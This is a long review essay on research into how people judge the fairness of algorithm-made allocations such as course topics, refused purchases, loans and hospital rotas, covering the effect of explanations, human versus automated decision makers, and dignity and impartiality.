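Esch and colleagues calculated Bayes factors to test whether explanations had any effect. A Bayes factor of 5 means that the data are five times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none, and a factor of 0.2 means the reverse. Before the study, they had decided to treat 5 or more as conclusive evidence for an effect and 0.2 or less as conclusive evidence against one.

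The Bayes factor for an effect of explanation on acceptance was 0.003, so the data were about 300 times more likely if explanations made no difference than if they did. The data were also about 75 times as likely if explanations mattered no more after a bad result than after a good one. For the other four measures, the data also favored no effect in both cases. If P in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's formula stands only for the explanation, b and d are both about zero. That leaves R = a + cO, so a person's reaction depends only on the result.

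This contrast may look too sharp for two reasons. A Bayes factor depends on which effect sizes the researchers considered plausible beforehand, and if they allow for very large ones, a small real effect can count as evidence of no effect. Esch and colleagues used their software's default settings, and their table of results gives no estimate of how much the explanations changed the ratings. The two treatments also differed in strength. Every participant experienced both getting their wish and not getting it, whereas the short explanation was only a couple of sentences.

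Participants were not necessarily selfish to judge the system by their own result. They had told it what they wanted, and most learned nothing about anyone else's share, so getting what they wanted was almost the only evidence they had that the system had used their answers.

How people saw the task also mattered, though much less than whether they got the result they wanted. Acceptance was 0.13 points higher for each standard deviation increase in how mechanical people considered the task. Among people who got an unwanted result, those who considered the task mechanical also thought the distribution was fairer than did those who considered it a human task. The evidence for this gap was strongest among readers of the long explanation. A diagram of a neural network may reassure people who think a machine suits the job and put off people who don't. If so, an average across everyone would hide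 both reactions. However, Esch and colleagues had not predicted this pattern in fairness ratings, and they did not find it in acceptance.

### Why the older pattern did not appear

These results conflict with Brockner and Wiesenfeld's claim that a fair process matters most after a bad outcome, and with the meta-analysis by Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, in which explanations also mattered most after a bad outcome. Several differences between the studies could account for the conflict.

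The explanations may have left out the information people wanted. Both were rule explanations, so they described how the system worked but not why a particular person had lost, a limitation that Esch and colleagues acknowledge. If someone misses out on a garden plot, telling her that the system considered her preferences doesn't tell her why somebody else got it. The experiment can't show whether this omission mattered, because no group received an outcome explanation. Testing that would have required a fourth group who read something like "twelve people who wanted this plot had waited longer than you".

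Participants also read the explanation before they knew the result, so they had no bad news to make sense of yet. Esch and colleagues did not vary this order. The four Dutch experiments in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review give some reason to doubt that the order was decisive, because the older pattern appeared whether students learned about the procedure before or after the result. But those students learned how accurate the procedure was, which is easier to connect with a later disappointment than a list of factors is.

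The explanations may also have made the participants in Germany feel better informed, but the survey did not measure informational justice. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which explanations improved people's ratings of informational fairness, which were associated with higher ratings of overall fairness. Such an effect would not change the finding on acceptance, because the survey asked about acceptance directly.

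A bigger problem is that Esch and colleagues didn't check whether participants understood the explanations or found them adequate and convincing, though they did check that participants saw the wanted results as wanted. In the older research, explanations helped only if people considered them sufficient and credible. The explanations here may have failed because they were poor, and we can't tell from the data whether better ones would have worked.

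Finally, participants knew that they would not really lose a garden plot or a kindergarten place, so they had little reason to care why the allocation went against them. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the personal relevance of the kindergarten places at 39 on average. The highest average rating was only 53, for working-time models.

The lack of real consequences can't be the whole answer, because the same imaginary results had a large effect on every rating. It would have to weaken reactions to explanations much more than reactions to results. That is possible, since people can easily imagine being pleased but may need a real loss to become curious about the reasons. In the meta-analysis of job applicants by Truxillo and colleagues, explanations also improved perceived fairness more in the field than in the laboratory. Unlike some of the other possibilities, this one can be checked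 against studies in which people had something to lose.

### Real course topics

In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), also at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, studied a real allocation. Students on 39 courses had to divide up topics for work such as presentations and projects. They entered their preferences in an online tool, and the same matching algorithm assigned the topics on every course. The researchers analysed answers from 329 people after excluding some students, including those who had taken part before.

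In some courses, the lecturer claimed to have assigned the topics personally, and took a two- or three-minute break to make this believable. In others, the lecturer said that an AI had assigned them and that the lecturer had no say. In both groups, some lecturers also told students twice that the process was fair, and students read this again in the survey. The rest did not mention fairness.

The survey covered all four kinds of justice, along with trust and emotions such as satisfaction and outrage. Neither the supposed decision maker nor the assurance of fairness made a noticeable difference to any of them. Students who were told that the process was fair rated informational justice at about 3.9 out of 5 on average, compared with about 3.8 among the others. The data were about five times as likely if the assurance had no effect on this rating as if it had one, which is much weaker evidence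 than in the online experiment. There was also evidence against the assurance helping disappointed students more.

Students who were happier with their topic gave higher ratings for trust, satisfaction and all four kinds of justice, and reported less outrage. The link was strongest for distributive justice and weakest for informational justice, but even there the Bayes factor was over a billion. Everyone on a course heard the same announcement, yet students who liked their topic thought the communication had been better. Ratings of an explanation can therefore reflect how pleased people are with the result.

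The paper's title states that the outcome's favourability "determines" how students see the allocation, but this is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers asked students afterwards how favourable the allocation had been, in the same survey as the questions about fairness, rather than assigning good and bad topics at random. A student who thought the process was fair may have come to see an ordinary topic as a good one. The two online experiments, which assigned outcomes at random, are better evidence that getting what one wants makes a decision seem fairer.

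The study also falls short as a test of explanations under real stakes, because no student received an explanation. Telling students that a process is fair gives them no reasons, and they may have expected a lecturer to say so whatever the process was like. Few of them had much to be upset about, either. Average outrage was about 2 out of 5, and Esch and colleagues suggest that future studies include much worse outcomes. They still recommend that universities explain their procedures, based on earlier research.

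### Refused purchases

In *Denied by an (unexplainable) algorithm*, Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues (2022) did give reasons to people with a real loss. They worked with an online shopping platform whose algorithm blocked purchases when it classified a buyer's account as having too little money. According to their INSEAD Knowledge article, *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*, the standard message cited unspecified "customer-related issues". For every seventh refusal in a sample of 16,399, the researchers added a sentence saying that the company blocked such purchases to protect customers' financial well-being. The average purchase was worth about $164.

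Every customer who got only the standard message contacted customer support. Those who also read the extra sentence were 7.4% less likely to do so, and the company resolved their enquiries nearly two hours faster on average. The study usefully adds to the surveys because it measured behaviour rather than opinion. The effect was small, though, since more than nine in ten customers still contacted support. Some of those who didn't may have thought it pointless rather than accepted the decision.

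The extra sentence gave only the purpose of the rule and no information about customers' own accounts, so an explanation doesn't have to cover the person's own case to have some effect. The study also differed from the German experiment in that the explanation came with the bad news and the loss was real. It can't show which of these differences mattered.

The study also can't show whether explanations help more after a bad result than after a good one, because it left out customers whose purchases went through. And blocking a purchase doesn't divide a limited resource, because nobody else gains what the customer loses.

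In a follow-up online experiment, Tomaino and colleagues gave people a test of visual perception and told them that they had failed. Those who could try again were more satisfied, and more likely to use their second chance, if they learned where they had gone wrong than if they learned only the purpose of the test or got no explanation. People without a second chance found both kinds of explanation equally satisfying, and better than none.

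Explanations may therefore be valuable partly because they help people get what they want next time. An explanation of an algorithm's allocation can't always do this, since other people's requests may change too.

*Algorithmic Inequality, Contestability, and Policy Support* (Pignataro, 2026) describes a preregistered trial in which about 12,000 people in Italy would read about a hypothetical public voucher scheme and be told, at random, that they had received or been denied a voucher. They could then give up tickets in a lottery for real money in return for an explanation, and those denied a voucher could also give up tickets to appeal. Because the tickets have real value, the design could show whether people who are denied a voucher want an explanation more than people who receive one.

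### Pleasing more people

Esch and colleagues conclude from the German experiment that the most direct way to gain acceptance is to design systems that give as many people as possible what they want. How many people a system can satisfy depends on the resource. If students prefer different topics, a good program can satisfy most of them. If six nurses all want the same weekend off and the ward can spare two, four will be disappointed whatever the program does.

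When a program can give more people what they want, it matters who those people are. Based on the estimate of 0.69 points, raising the share of people who get their wish from 60% to 80% would increase average acceptance by about 0.14 points. The increase would be the same even if the additional 20% all belonged to a group that was already doing well. Esch and colleagues warn that focusing on average satisfaction could neglect minorities in this way. People who repeatedly don't get their wish may also stop trusting and using such systems, and miss out on later benefits.

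People may support a system without accepting the result it gives them. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, asked representative samples in France, Germany and Italy to evaluate six systems in areas such as health, employment and public services. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description modestly increased people's willingness to let the systems make decisions. This is closer to asking the public whether hospitals should use scheduling software than to asking a nurse whether she accepts her rota. An explanation might increase public support for the software but do little to help the nurse accept losing her weekend.

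Wang and colleagues advise that organisations using feedback to check whether an algorithm is fair should take into account whether each person got a good or a bad result. A hospital that did this could tell whether complaints about its rota software came mainly from nurses with bad rotas. It would still have to examine the rotas to find out whether the same nurses kept getting bad ones.

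## Whether an explanation counts for as much when a machine gives it

In the pay-cut study, the company president explained the decision in person and took questions for about an hour. Much of the older research is about explanations like this one, given by someone who made the decision or could answer for it. If a program turns down a nurse's request and displays the reason, she may not react as she would to the same words from her manager. She may expect less from a program, but she may also find its reasons easier to believe because friendships on the ward don't influence it.

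### A refused holiday request

In *What to expect from opening up 'black boxes'?*, an online study, Schlicker, Langer and colleagues (2021) asked 209 healthcare professionals to imagine that either a human or an automated agent had turned down their holiday request. Some participants got no explanation, while others got one based on either equality or equity (shares in proportion to what people contribute).

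Leaving out the explanation for refusing a request lowered participants' ratings of informational justice when a human refused, but not when an automated agent did. Participants also thought the human gave them more voice and the automated agent decided more consistently.

Although nobody lost a real holiday, the task is close to dividing a limited resource, because a ward can spare only so many people at once and both explanations appealed to a standard for sharing.

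There are at least two ways to read the result. People may expect reasons from a manager, and resent not getting them, but expect none from software. If so, explanations from software will start to matter to hospital staff once they have learned to expect them. Or the automated agent's explanations may have left people no better informed, in which case a hospital needs more informative ones.

In the second part of the study, participants took the manager's role and could hand the decision over to an automated system. Those who handed over an unpleasant decision often placed responsibility elsewhere, and they responded differently when the affected person asked for reasons. So software can also change the explanations people give, since a manager who lets a program refuse holiday requests may no longer have their own reasons to offer.

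### Refused places

A much larger experiment points in nearly the opposite direction. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, surveyed 4,250 people who resembled the German population in age, gender and education. Each participant read about three people who had applied to a public authority: an asylum seeker who wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother seeking a place in a bilingual daycare centre, and a graduate applying for a master's course. In one version, an official had signed the decision. In the other, an unsigned letter stated that the decision was fully automated.

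The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, the mother received one of the following:

- no reason
- an empty reason, that the authority followed the applicable regulations
- the general rule, which concerned the capacity of the centres she had chosen, the distance from her home and the starting date
- the rule and a "what if", that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away
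- the rule and the cause, that the centres she had named had no free place.

Participants rated how fair the decision was and how fairly the applicant was treated, each from 1 to 7, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The table shows how many points each kind of reason added compared with a letter that gave no reason.

| | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reason | 0.39 | 0.30 |
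| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Rule and "what if" | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Rule and cause | 0.82 | 1.22 |

People rated automated decisions 0.58 points lower than human ones when no reason was given. The gap shrank to about 0.2 points when the reason addressed the applicant's own case. It almost disappeared for university admission but remained for daycare.

Only the reasons about the applicant's own case clearly raised fairness ratings more for automated decisions than for human ones. With the general rule, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This may partly explain why the results differ from those of Schlicker and colleagues, whose explanations appealed to general norms. The studies also used different measures, as Henning and Langenbach asked how fair the decision was and Schlicker and colleagues asked about informational justice. In addition, the German participants read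 about other people's disappointments, while the healthcare professionals imagined their own.

The online allocation study by Esch and colleagues tested only rule explanations and found no effect on acceptance. In this experiment, when the decision was automated, a reason about the person's own case added more than twice as much to fairness ratings as the rule alone did. This suggests that Esch and colleagues left out the more useful kind of explanation, although fairness ratings do not measure whether people would accept the decision.

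All three cases involve places or transfers that an authority has to ration, so the study is closer to allocation than most research on machine explanations. But the two individual explanations in the daycare letters left out which families got the places and why their claims were stronger. The "what if" explanation also did significantly worse than the causal one in this case, whoever had decided, perhaps because it sounded as if the mother were to blame for wanting a centre within walking distance.

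Readers of the university letters rated the empty reason about as highly as the individual ones when an official had signed, but they rated the individual reasons higher when the decision was automated. They may assume that an official who cites the regulations has looked at the file, and be less willing to assume this of a program.

### The same explanation from a person and a program

Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*, analysed answers from 196 people who read that a company had refused somebody a loan. They changed only the source of the explanation, which half the participants believed was an automated system and half believed was a company representative. The explanation listed eleven factors, such as income and credit history, ranked them by importance, and described three changes that would each have led to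 approval.

The automated system scored 3.68 out of 5 for informational fairness, the researchers' term for informational justice, and the human scored 3.47, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers had expected people to prefer the human. Ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly.

A loan decision of this kind differs from dividing a limited resource. The study also had no group without an explanation, so it can show that people rated the same text higher when it was attributed to a machine, but not whether an explanation helps more when a machine gives it than when a person does. The text itself came from a computer model and ranked eleven factors, which people would expect from a program but might find evasive from a loan officer.

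Schoeffer and colleagues then split the participants in half by how much they said they knew about AI. Those who claimed to know more rated the machine higher than the human on both informational fairness and trustworthiness. Among the others, neither difference was significant. The researchers concluded that knowledge of AI changes how people respond, but they tested each half separately. A significant result in one half and not in the other is weak evidence that the halves differ, particularly with only about 100 people in each.

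### Four styles side by side

The form of an explanation may matter as well as its source. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared four styles of explanation that a program could produce automatically. The examples below apply each style to Sarah, a driver who just misses her insurer's cheapest rate.

| Style | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
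| Input influence | How strongly each fact counted for or against the person | "Driving at night counted strongly against you." |
| Sensitivity | How far a fact would have to change to alter the result | "You would have qualified with half as much night driving." |
| Case-based | The most similar earlier case | "Claire had a similar record and then had an accident." |
| Demographic | Results for people in the same categories | "Four in ten drivers of your age get this rate." |

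Binns and colleagues first interviewed 19 people about five kinds of decision: loans, promotions, car insurance, frozen bank accounts, and the choice of passengers to move off an overbooked flight. The flight is the closest to allocation, because there are more passengers than seats. But almost all the interviewees judged the flight cases very unfair and undeserved, so Binns and colleagues dropped them from their later online experiments. The statistical results therefore come from decisions about individuals. Explanations seem to have done little to persuade interviewees to accept the flight decisions, the only ones in which people were plainly competing for something scarce.

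In the first online experiment, 325 people each read 12 cases. One group saw no explanations, and each of the other four groups saw one style of explanation throughout. The style made little difference, except to how fair people found the process for loans and how appropriate they found the factors.

In the second study, 65 people read about applicants turned down by four lenders or four insurers, each of which explained its decision in a different style. This time, the style affected how fair the process and how appropriate the factors seemed, and for loans it also affected whether the applicant seemed to deserve the result. Case-based explanations did worst, most consistently when compared with sensitivity explanations.

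Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing the same style get used to it and pay attention to the applicants instead. In the second experiment, the applicant stayed the same while the explanation changed, so the explanation stood out. Participants may also have thought they were being asked to rank the four styles. Alternatively, people may care mostly about which facts a decision uses, and these were the same in every style.

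A nurse who gets a rota from the same program every month is like the first group. She will rarely see how another program would have explained it, so the hospital may gain little by perfecting the style of its explanations. Somebody who applies to several lenders is more like the second group. Comparison can matter for rules too. Hosseini and colleagues cite studies in which people read descriptions of several methods for dividing goods and tended to choose the more sophisticated ones over letting one person divide and the other pick, though few employees get to choose the method.

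Case-based explanations did poorly, but this is not evidence against telling people about others' claims in an allocation. Claire resembles Sarah but isn't competing with her, and participants objected to judging one person by what another had done. But when Ben learns how many points Ana gave to good A, he learns of a claim that conflicted with his own.

Binns and colleagues also checked whether people's judgements of software correlate with one another as their judgements of managers do. They measured informational justice with a single statement about understanding how the system reached the decision. Agreement with it correlated at .40 with the perceived fairness of the process and at .36 with the perception that the person deserved the outcome. These correlations are similar to those in the 2001 meta-analysis, though the one for process is a little weaker.

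### How much people want to know

*There Is Not Enough Information* (Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski, 2022), a later study of refused loans, randomly assigned 397 people to four groups, with each group after the first seeing everything the previous group saw and something more. The last column shows how many felt they still lacked the information to judge whether the procedure was fair.

| What participants saw | Informational fairness (1 to 5) | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Wanted more information |
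|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Also the factors and the applicant's details | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| Also the factors ranked by importance | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| Also three changes that would have led to approval | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

The list of factors alone did not significantly change informational fairness, but each later addition did. Overall, trustworthiness rose about half as much, and no single addition raised it significantly.

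The rise in informational fairness is unsurprising, because the questions were largely about whether people had received enough information. When Schoeffer and colleagues controlled for how well informed people felt, the remaining effect of extra information on trust was slightly negative. Some of that information gave people something to dislike, such as the use of gender as a factor, although several were reassured to learn that gender ranked last.

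The four groups also differed in the kind of information they received, not only the amount. Only the last three learned that an automated system had made the decision, and a ranking differs in kind from a list of changes. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the amount of information from the effect of its content.

The written answers are a better guide to what a useful explanation contains. People who saw the factors wanted to know:

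- which factors had counted for the applicant and which against
- what thresholds the applicant had to meet
- why the system considered these factors and not others, such as earlier loans.

After people read which changes would have led to approval, none asked why the system had refused the loan. Some still wanted to know the thresholds, and a few noticed an apparent contradiction. The length of the loan was near the bottom of the ranking, yet changing it would have been enough for approval.

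A hospital could answer some of these questions about a rota. It could tell the nurse whether seniority counts for or against her and why the program considers contract hours. It would be harder to tell her what the threshold is or what change would help, because both depend on what her colleagues ask for.

In Kizilcec's study of grades, extra detail lowered disappointed learners' trust, but that detail was the separate grades behind a bad result. In the loan study, the explanations ended with something the applicant could do. Going by these two studies, people respond less to the length of an explanation than to whether it answers a question they have.

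In the 2022 study, people who rated their own knowledge of AI higher also felt better informed, perhaps because they understood more of the same text. But the participants were about 26 on average, nearly half were students, and people who like technology may overrate their knowledge of it. In Lee and Baykal's study of chores, the trend for knowledge of programming was the opposite.

### Whether a machine has reasons

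Some people doubt that a program's decision can be fair or unfair at all. An interviewee in Binns and colleagues' study found it hard to judge a computer "if you tell it to do something and it just does it". To someone who thinks this way, an explanation describes how the program works but cannot justify the result.

Others think a decision is fair because nobody exercised judgement. A participant in the 2021 loan study wrote that an "Automated system is fair by design", and several others praised the system for using only numbers, though another pointed out that "someone decided to program it that way". The belief that automated decisions are fair could raise the ratings of a machine's explanation whatever the explanation contained.

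That last remark fits fairness theory, in which blame depends on whether someone could have acted differently. A program that follows a fixed rule cannot act differently, so the nurse learns nothing from hearing that it had to give her three weekend nights. An explanation that covers only the calculation leaves out the people who chose the rule, whom she could hold responsible.

Involving a person in an algorithmic decision can also make it seem fairer. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 people in total. People considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than decisions by a human, but the gap disappeared when a human consulted the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. These decisions were rulings on individual cases and did not divide resources among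 claimants, but the results suggest that a hospital could improve how staff see its rota by having a manager review it. Henning and Langenbach came close to the same result by giving better reasons, without involving a human.

### Explanations in conversation

Participants in these loan, holiday and daycare studies read a fixed text. The experiments from 2018 to 2022 also took place before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had used software that could answer "why?" in ordinary language. If Schlicker and colleagues' participants forgave the automated agent for giving no explanation because they didn't expect one, people who are used to chatbots may be less forgiving. The 2024 German results would fit such a change, since leaving out an individual reason counted against automated decisions more than human ones. But the studies differ in too many other ways to show that expectations have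 shifted.

A conversation could help because people want to know different things. *Explainability in AI-based shift scheduling* describes a tool that explains computer-made rotas through an introduction, "what if" scenarios, lessons on how the system works and answers to common questions. Most people in a user survey found it intuitive and understandable, but they preferred different kinds of explanation. Shift scheduling is a real allocation problem, although understanding a rota doesn't mean accepting it. A language model could let each nurse go straight to her own question. It might also score well on Colquitt's questionnaire, which includes a question on whether the communication suited the person's individual needs.

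The drawback is that a model may give different answers to two nurses with the same complaint, whereas a printed notice gives everyone the same words. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out five ways in which a model's justifications can differ unfairly between groups of people: length, emotional tone, certainty, linguistic sophistication, and faithfulness to the decision. For example, one nurse might get a long, sympathetic reply and another a short, confident one.

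The framework leaves out factual correctness because checking it would have required reliable labels or expert judgement on a large scale. Correctness is easier to check for an allocation algorithm with a known rule, because the hospital can keep the requests and the calculation and compare the model's explanation to each nurse with what the program did.

Some researchers have used language models as the audience for explanations. In *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), software agents built on language models rated proposals for splitting resources. The proposals varied in tone and in whether they included a justification. A respectful tone raised ratings of interpersonal fairness. A justification raised ratings of informational fairness, even when the tone was rude. The agents rated the same explanation as less informative when the split was less equal.

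The task is to divide resources, and the ratings closely follow Greenberg's distinction between interpersonal and informational justice. But language models learn from text that includes decades of writing about fairness, so they may reproduce the theory without predicting how a person who got the smaller share would react.

*Fair Like Us?* (2026) compares how people and language models judge divisions of goods. People were less likely to consider a division fair when they had more detailed information about how much everyone valued the goods. Several of the models showed the same effect, but DeepSeek-R1, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, became more likely to consider a division fair. A researcher who used that model in place of human participants would have wrongly concluded that the extra detail makes people more likely to consider a division fair.

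Like people, the models were more likely to call a share "acceptable" than to call it "fair". A nurse could likewise call her three weekend nights acceptable but not fair, and a survey that measured only acceptance would not pick up her objection.

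## Respect and dignity when no person decides

A nurse can understand why she has three weekend nights, and even accept them, but still feel that the hospital has treated her as a number. Her complaint is about interpersonal rather than informational justice. Staff who find a rota program degrading could still give it a decent score for interpersonal justice on Colquitt's questionnaire, because its messages contain no improper remarks and can be written politely.

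If software can treat someone with respect at all, this could mean several things:

- wording: the message is courteous and acknowledges that the rota is hard on her
- attention: the decision took her particular circumstances into account
- answerability: there is a person who stands behind the decision, whom she can question and who can change it.

A hospital can provide courtesy, attention to a nurse's circumstances, or an answerable manager without providing the other two. Its scheduling program might send a nurse a warm message thanking her by name but take no account of the fact that her father is dying. A rota that does allow for his illness might come with a curt notice. A manager might sign every rota without reading it, which makes him answerable for it even though nobody has paid attention to the nurse's situation.

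According to the relational view, people value an explanation partly because someone took the trouble to give it. An automated explanation is a weaker sign of that effort, because a program can send a thousand considerate messages as easily as one.

### Good and bad news from a machine

In *AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (2022), Bankins, Formosa and colleagues asked 446 working adults in North America to imagine decisions about hiring, training, work allocation, bonuses, promotion and dismissal. Each participant read up to three scenarios. In each one, either a manager or an "AI algorithm" had analysed the same data and made a decision that was good or bad for the participant. One scenario was clearly an allocation, because it involved a training course with limited places. The decision maker sent no message in any scenario, so wording can't explain the differences in the table.

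| | Algorithm, bad decision | Manager, bad decision | Algorithm, good decision | Manager, good decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful treatment (1 to 5) | 2.92 | 3.06 | 3.29 | 3.88 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 2.98 | 3.31 | 3.78 |
| Right decision maker for the job (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.55 | 4.41 | 5.49 |
| Dehumanisation (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.05 | 3.42 | 2.53 |

After a bad decision, participants rated the manager's treatment only 0.14 points more respectful than the algorithm's, which was not a significant difference. The difference was 0.59 points after a good decision, perhaps because people take being picked for a course by a manager as a compliment.

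Participants felt more dehumanised, meaning treated as an object by the decision maker, when an algorithm gave them what they wanted than when a manager turned them down. On the other measures, by contrast, a favourable decision by an algorithm did at least about as well as an unfavourable one by a manager. Outcome favourability had a large effect in the allocation studies by Esch and colleagues, but it apparently does not cancel out the feeling of being dehumanised.

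Participants' comments suggest why people who felt like objects nonetheless rated the algorithm about as respectful as a manager who had also turned them down. In about 13% of the remarks about algorithms, participants called the treatment neither respectful nor disrespectful, or neither fair nor unfair, compared with 2% to 3% of the remarks about managers. One participant wrote that the algorithm was "not a real person" and so could be neither. Someone who thinks this may give the algorithm a 3, the middle of the scale, because the question doesn't seem to apply, whereas a 3 for a manager means that he was moderately respectful.

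Disappointment also affected the reasons people gave in their comments. After an unfavorable decision by the algorithm, 17.8% of comments were complaints that it had used irrelevant or flawed data or missed something important, compared with 8.9% after a favorable decision, although the data were the same.

### Assigning shifts and judging people

Reactions also depend on what the algorithm decides. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) had 228 people in the United States each read about one decision by a manager or an algorithm. A factory worker got a machine part to maintain, a café worker had to come in at a few hours' notice, an engineer applied for a job, or a call-centre worker received an evaluation based on recorded calls. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how they thought the worker would feel, with higher numbers meaning more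 positive feelings.

| | Fairness: manager | Fairness: algorithm | Feelings: manager | Feelings: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work assignment | 6.21 | 5.90 | 4.70 | 4.61 |
| Shift scheduling | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.07 | 2.86 |
| Hiring | 5.78 | 4.20 | 4.55 | 3.75 |
| Evaluation | 6.11 | 3.39 | 4.39 | 3.23 |

People found the algorithm much less fair at hiring and evaluation, although Lee had predicted they would find it fairer because it leaves less room for favouritism. Many doubted that a computer could recognise a good candidate or understand a conversation, and some found the idea demeaning. One wrote that the job applicant would feel "like a machine being chosen by a machine".

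For assigning work and scheduling shifts, the differences between manager and algorithm were small and not significant. This is encouraging for a hospital with a rota program, but only about 28 people read each version. Going by Lee's standard errors, the true difference in fairness for scheduling could be from about 0.6 points in the algorithm's favour to about 1.3 points in the manager's. Participants disliked the short notice whether a manager or an algorithm had decided, so the café could have gained more by announcing shifts earlier than by putting a human in charge. Some also objected that an algorithm wouldn't know how far the worker had to travel or whether he was under unusual stress.

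Allocations can resemble either kind of decision. A program that divides weekends according to nurses' requests is close to Lee's scheduling case. If it instead gave the best shifts to the nurses with the highest commitment scores, it would be evaluating them, and these results suggest the nurses would resent it far more.

Lee ran the experiment in 2016 and expected that people's ideas about which tasks need a human would change as technology improved. Doubts about whether a computer can interpret a tone of voice should matter less now. The objection that being judged by a machine is demeaning may last longer, because it doesn't depend on how well the machine judges.

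Lee also worried that people might think less of jobs once algorithms managed them. Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this in five preregistered studies. People believed that being managed by an algorithm lowers a worker's status in the eyes of others, because they took it as a sign that the work isn't complex. If nurses think the same way, and a hospital automates the rota on one ward but leaves it to the manager on another, nurses on the automated ward may conclude that they have lower standing even before the program assigns any shifts, and better wording in its messages would not address this.

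### The complaint about numbers

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, call the complaint behind many of these reactions reductionism. They argue that people assume an algorithm turns qualities such as leadership into numbers or leaves them out, and so can't take the context of a person's performance into account. People conclude that the algorithm decides less fairly than a manager because it uses less accurate information.

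In their first study, 199 people read that a company was promoting or laying off half its staff. Those who read that managers had chosen the employees rated the decision 4.92 out of 7 for fairness, compared with 4.21 among those who read that an algorithm had chosen them. Participants thought managers and algorithms gave similar weight to measurable factors such as hours worked, but that managers gave more weight to leadership, attitude and potential (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.53 for algorithms).

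Participants also believed that the algorithm considered more factors in total, about 7.5 compared with 6.0. A hospital that advertises how many variables its rota program uses may therefore not be addressing what people object to.

In the second study, Newman and colleagues told 1,654 employees at a large private university about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Either an algorithm or a human resources team would decide, based on either measurable factors, such as hours and completed projects, or personal qualities, such as leadership and potential for growth.

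| | Fairness (1 to 7) | Commitment to the university (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 3.35 | 3.63 |
| Human team | 3.52 | 3.80 |
| Measurable factors | 3.30 | 3.60 |
| Personal qualities | 3.58 | 3.83 |

The information considered affected ratings somewhat more than who decided, though both effects were small. Fairness ratings of the algorithm and the team differed by 0.17 points, about a quarter of the gap in the first study. Considering personal qualities improved ratings of the algorithm about as much as ratings of the team. On these figures, employees should find an algorithm that considers personal qualities about as fair as a team that looks only at numbers. This suggests a hospital can address part of the complaint by changing what its program considers.

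Newman and colleagues treat reductionism mainly as a problem of accuracy, although they add that refusing someone a promotion without looking at all the relevant facts probably feels disrespectful too. Evidence from the hospital that the program decides better than her manager did should satisfy the nurse if she is worried about accuracy, but not if her objection is about dignity. Newman and colleagues mention engineers at Google who rejected an algorithm for hiring and promotion even though management could show that it was just as accurate and more efficient. Their objection looks like one about dignity, but they may also have wanted to keep control of such decisions.

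*Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* reports a survey that linked algorithmic evaluation to job satisfaction mainly through employees' sense that the organisation dehumanised them, rather than through their workload. This suggests that dignity matters, but the survey can't establish causation, and people who already dislike their jobs may be quicker to find an evaluation dehumanising.

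In allocation, the complaint about numbers can be literally true, because points such as Ben's leave out why somebody wants something. If the hospital's request form has no space for reasons, the program can't account for the nurse wanting Saturday off for a funeral.

But points also protect people's dignity in one respect, because a nurse who ranks her weekends doesn't have to tell her manager about a miscarriage or a custody dispute to get one of them off. A hospital can't consider a nurse's circumstances without knowing them, and some people would rather accept a worse rota than plead for a better one. The hospital could make giving reasons optional, but nurses who kept theirs private might then lose out to those who shared them.

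### Impartiality

Treating someone like everyone else can also be a way of respecting them, and people expect this of machines. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to compare a company where a manager chose whom to hire with one where an AI did. On average, they expected the AI to be more impartial, with a rating of 4.2 on a scale from −10 (the manager) to +10 (the AI). Yet 77% wanted the manager to decide on their own application. They also thought they had a better chance of getting the job with the manager, and one explained that a machine "doesn’t take into account my charm".

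In the second experiment, 369 people chose whether an impartial AI or a biased human should make decisions about jobs, layoffs, university places and loans. When the human was biased in their favour, 63% chose the human. The share fell to 37% when they didn't know which way the bias went, and to 19% when it went against them.

The third experiment, with 318 people, was less explicit about bias. Participants imagined that they were retail managers applying for a new job, and that people in their industry either respected them or looked down on them. Among those who imagined being respected, 19% chose an AI interviewer, compared with 41% of those who imagined being looked down on. Most people in both groups still chose the human. Claudy and colleagues write that the preference for humans reverses when people think about human bias, but this happened in the second experiment and not in the third.

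The choices are weaker evidence about fairness than they seem, because in the second experiment Claudy and colleagues asked which procedure people would prefer if they wanted to secure the outcome. A person who wants a loan has good reason to choose a lender who favours them, even if that is unfair. The results do show that people's dislike of algorithms weakens when the human alternative is bad.

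Someone who finds algorithmic decisions demeaning could accept all of this and reply that a decision can be impartial without being respectful, as when a program ignores every nurse's family troubles. Bankins and colleagues' participants praised algorithms more often than managers for lacking bias, and worried more about bias in managers, but they still felt more dehumanised by algorithms than by managers.

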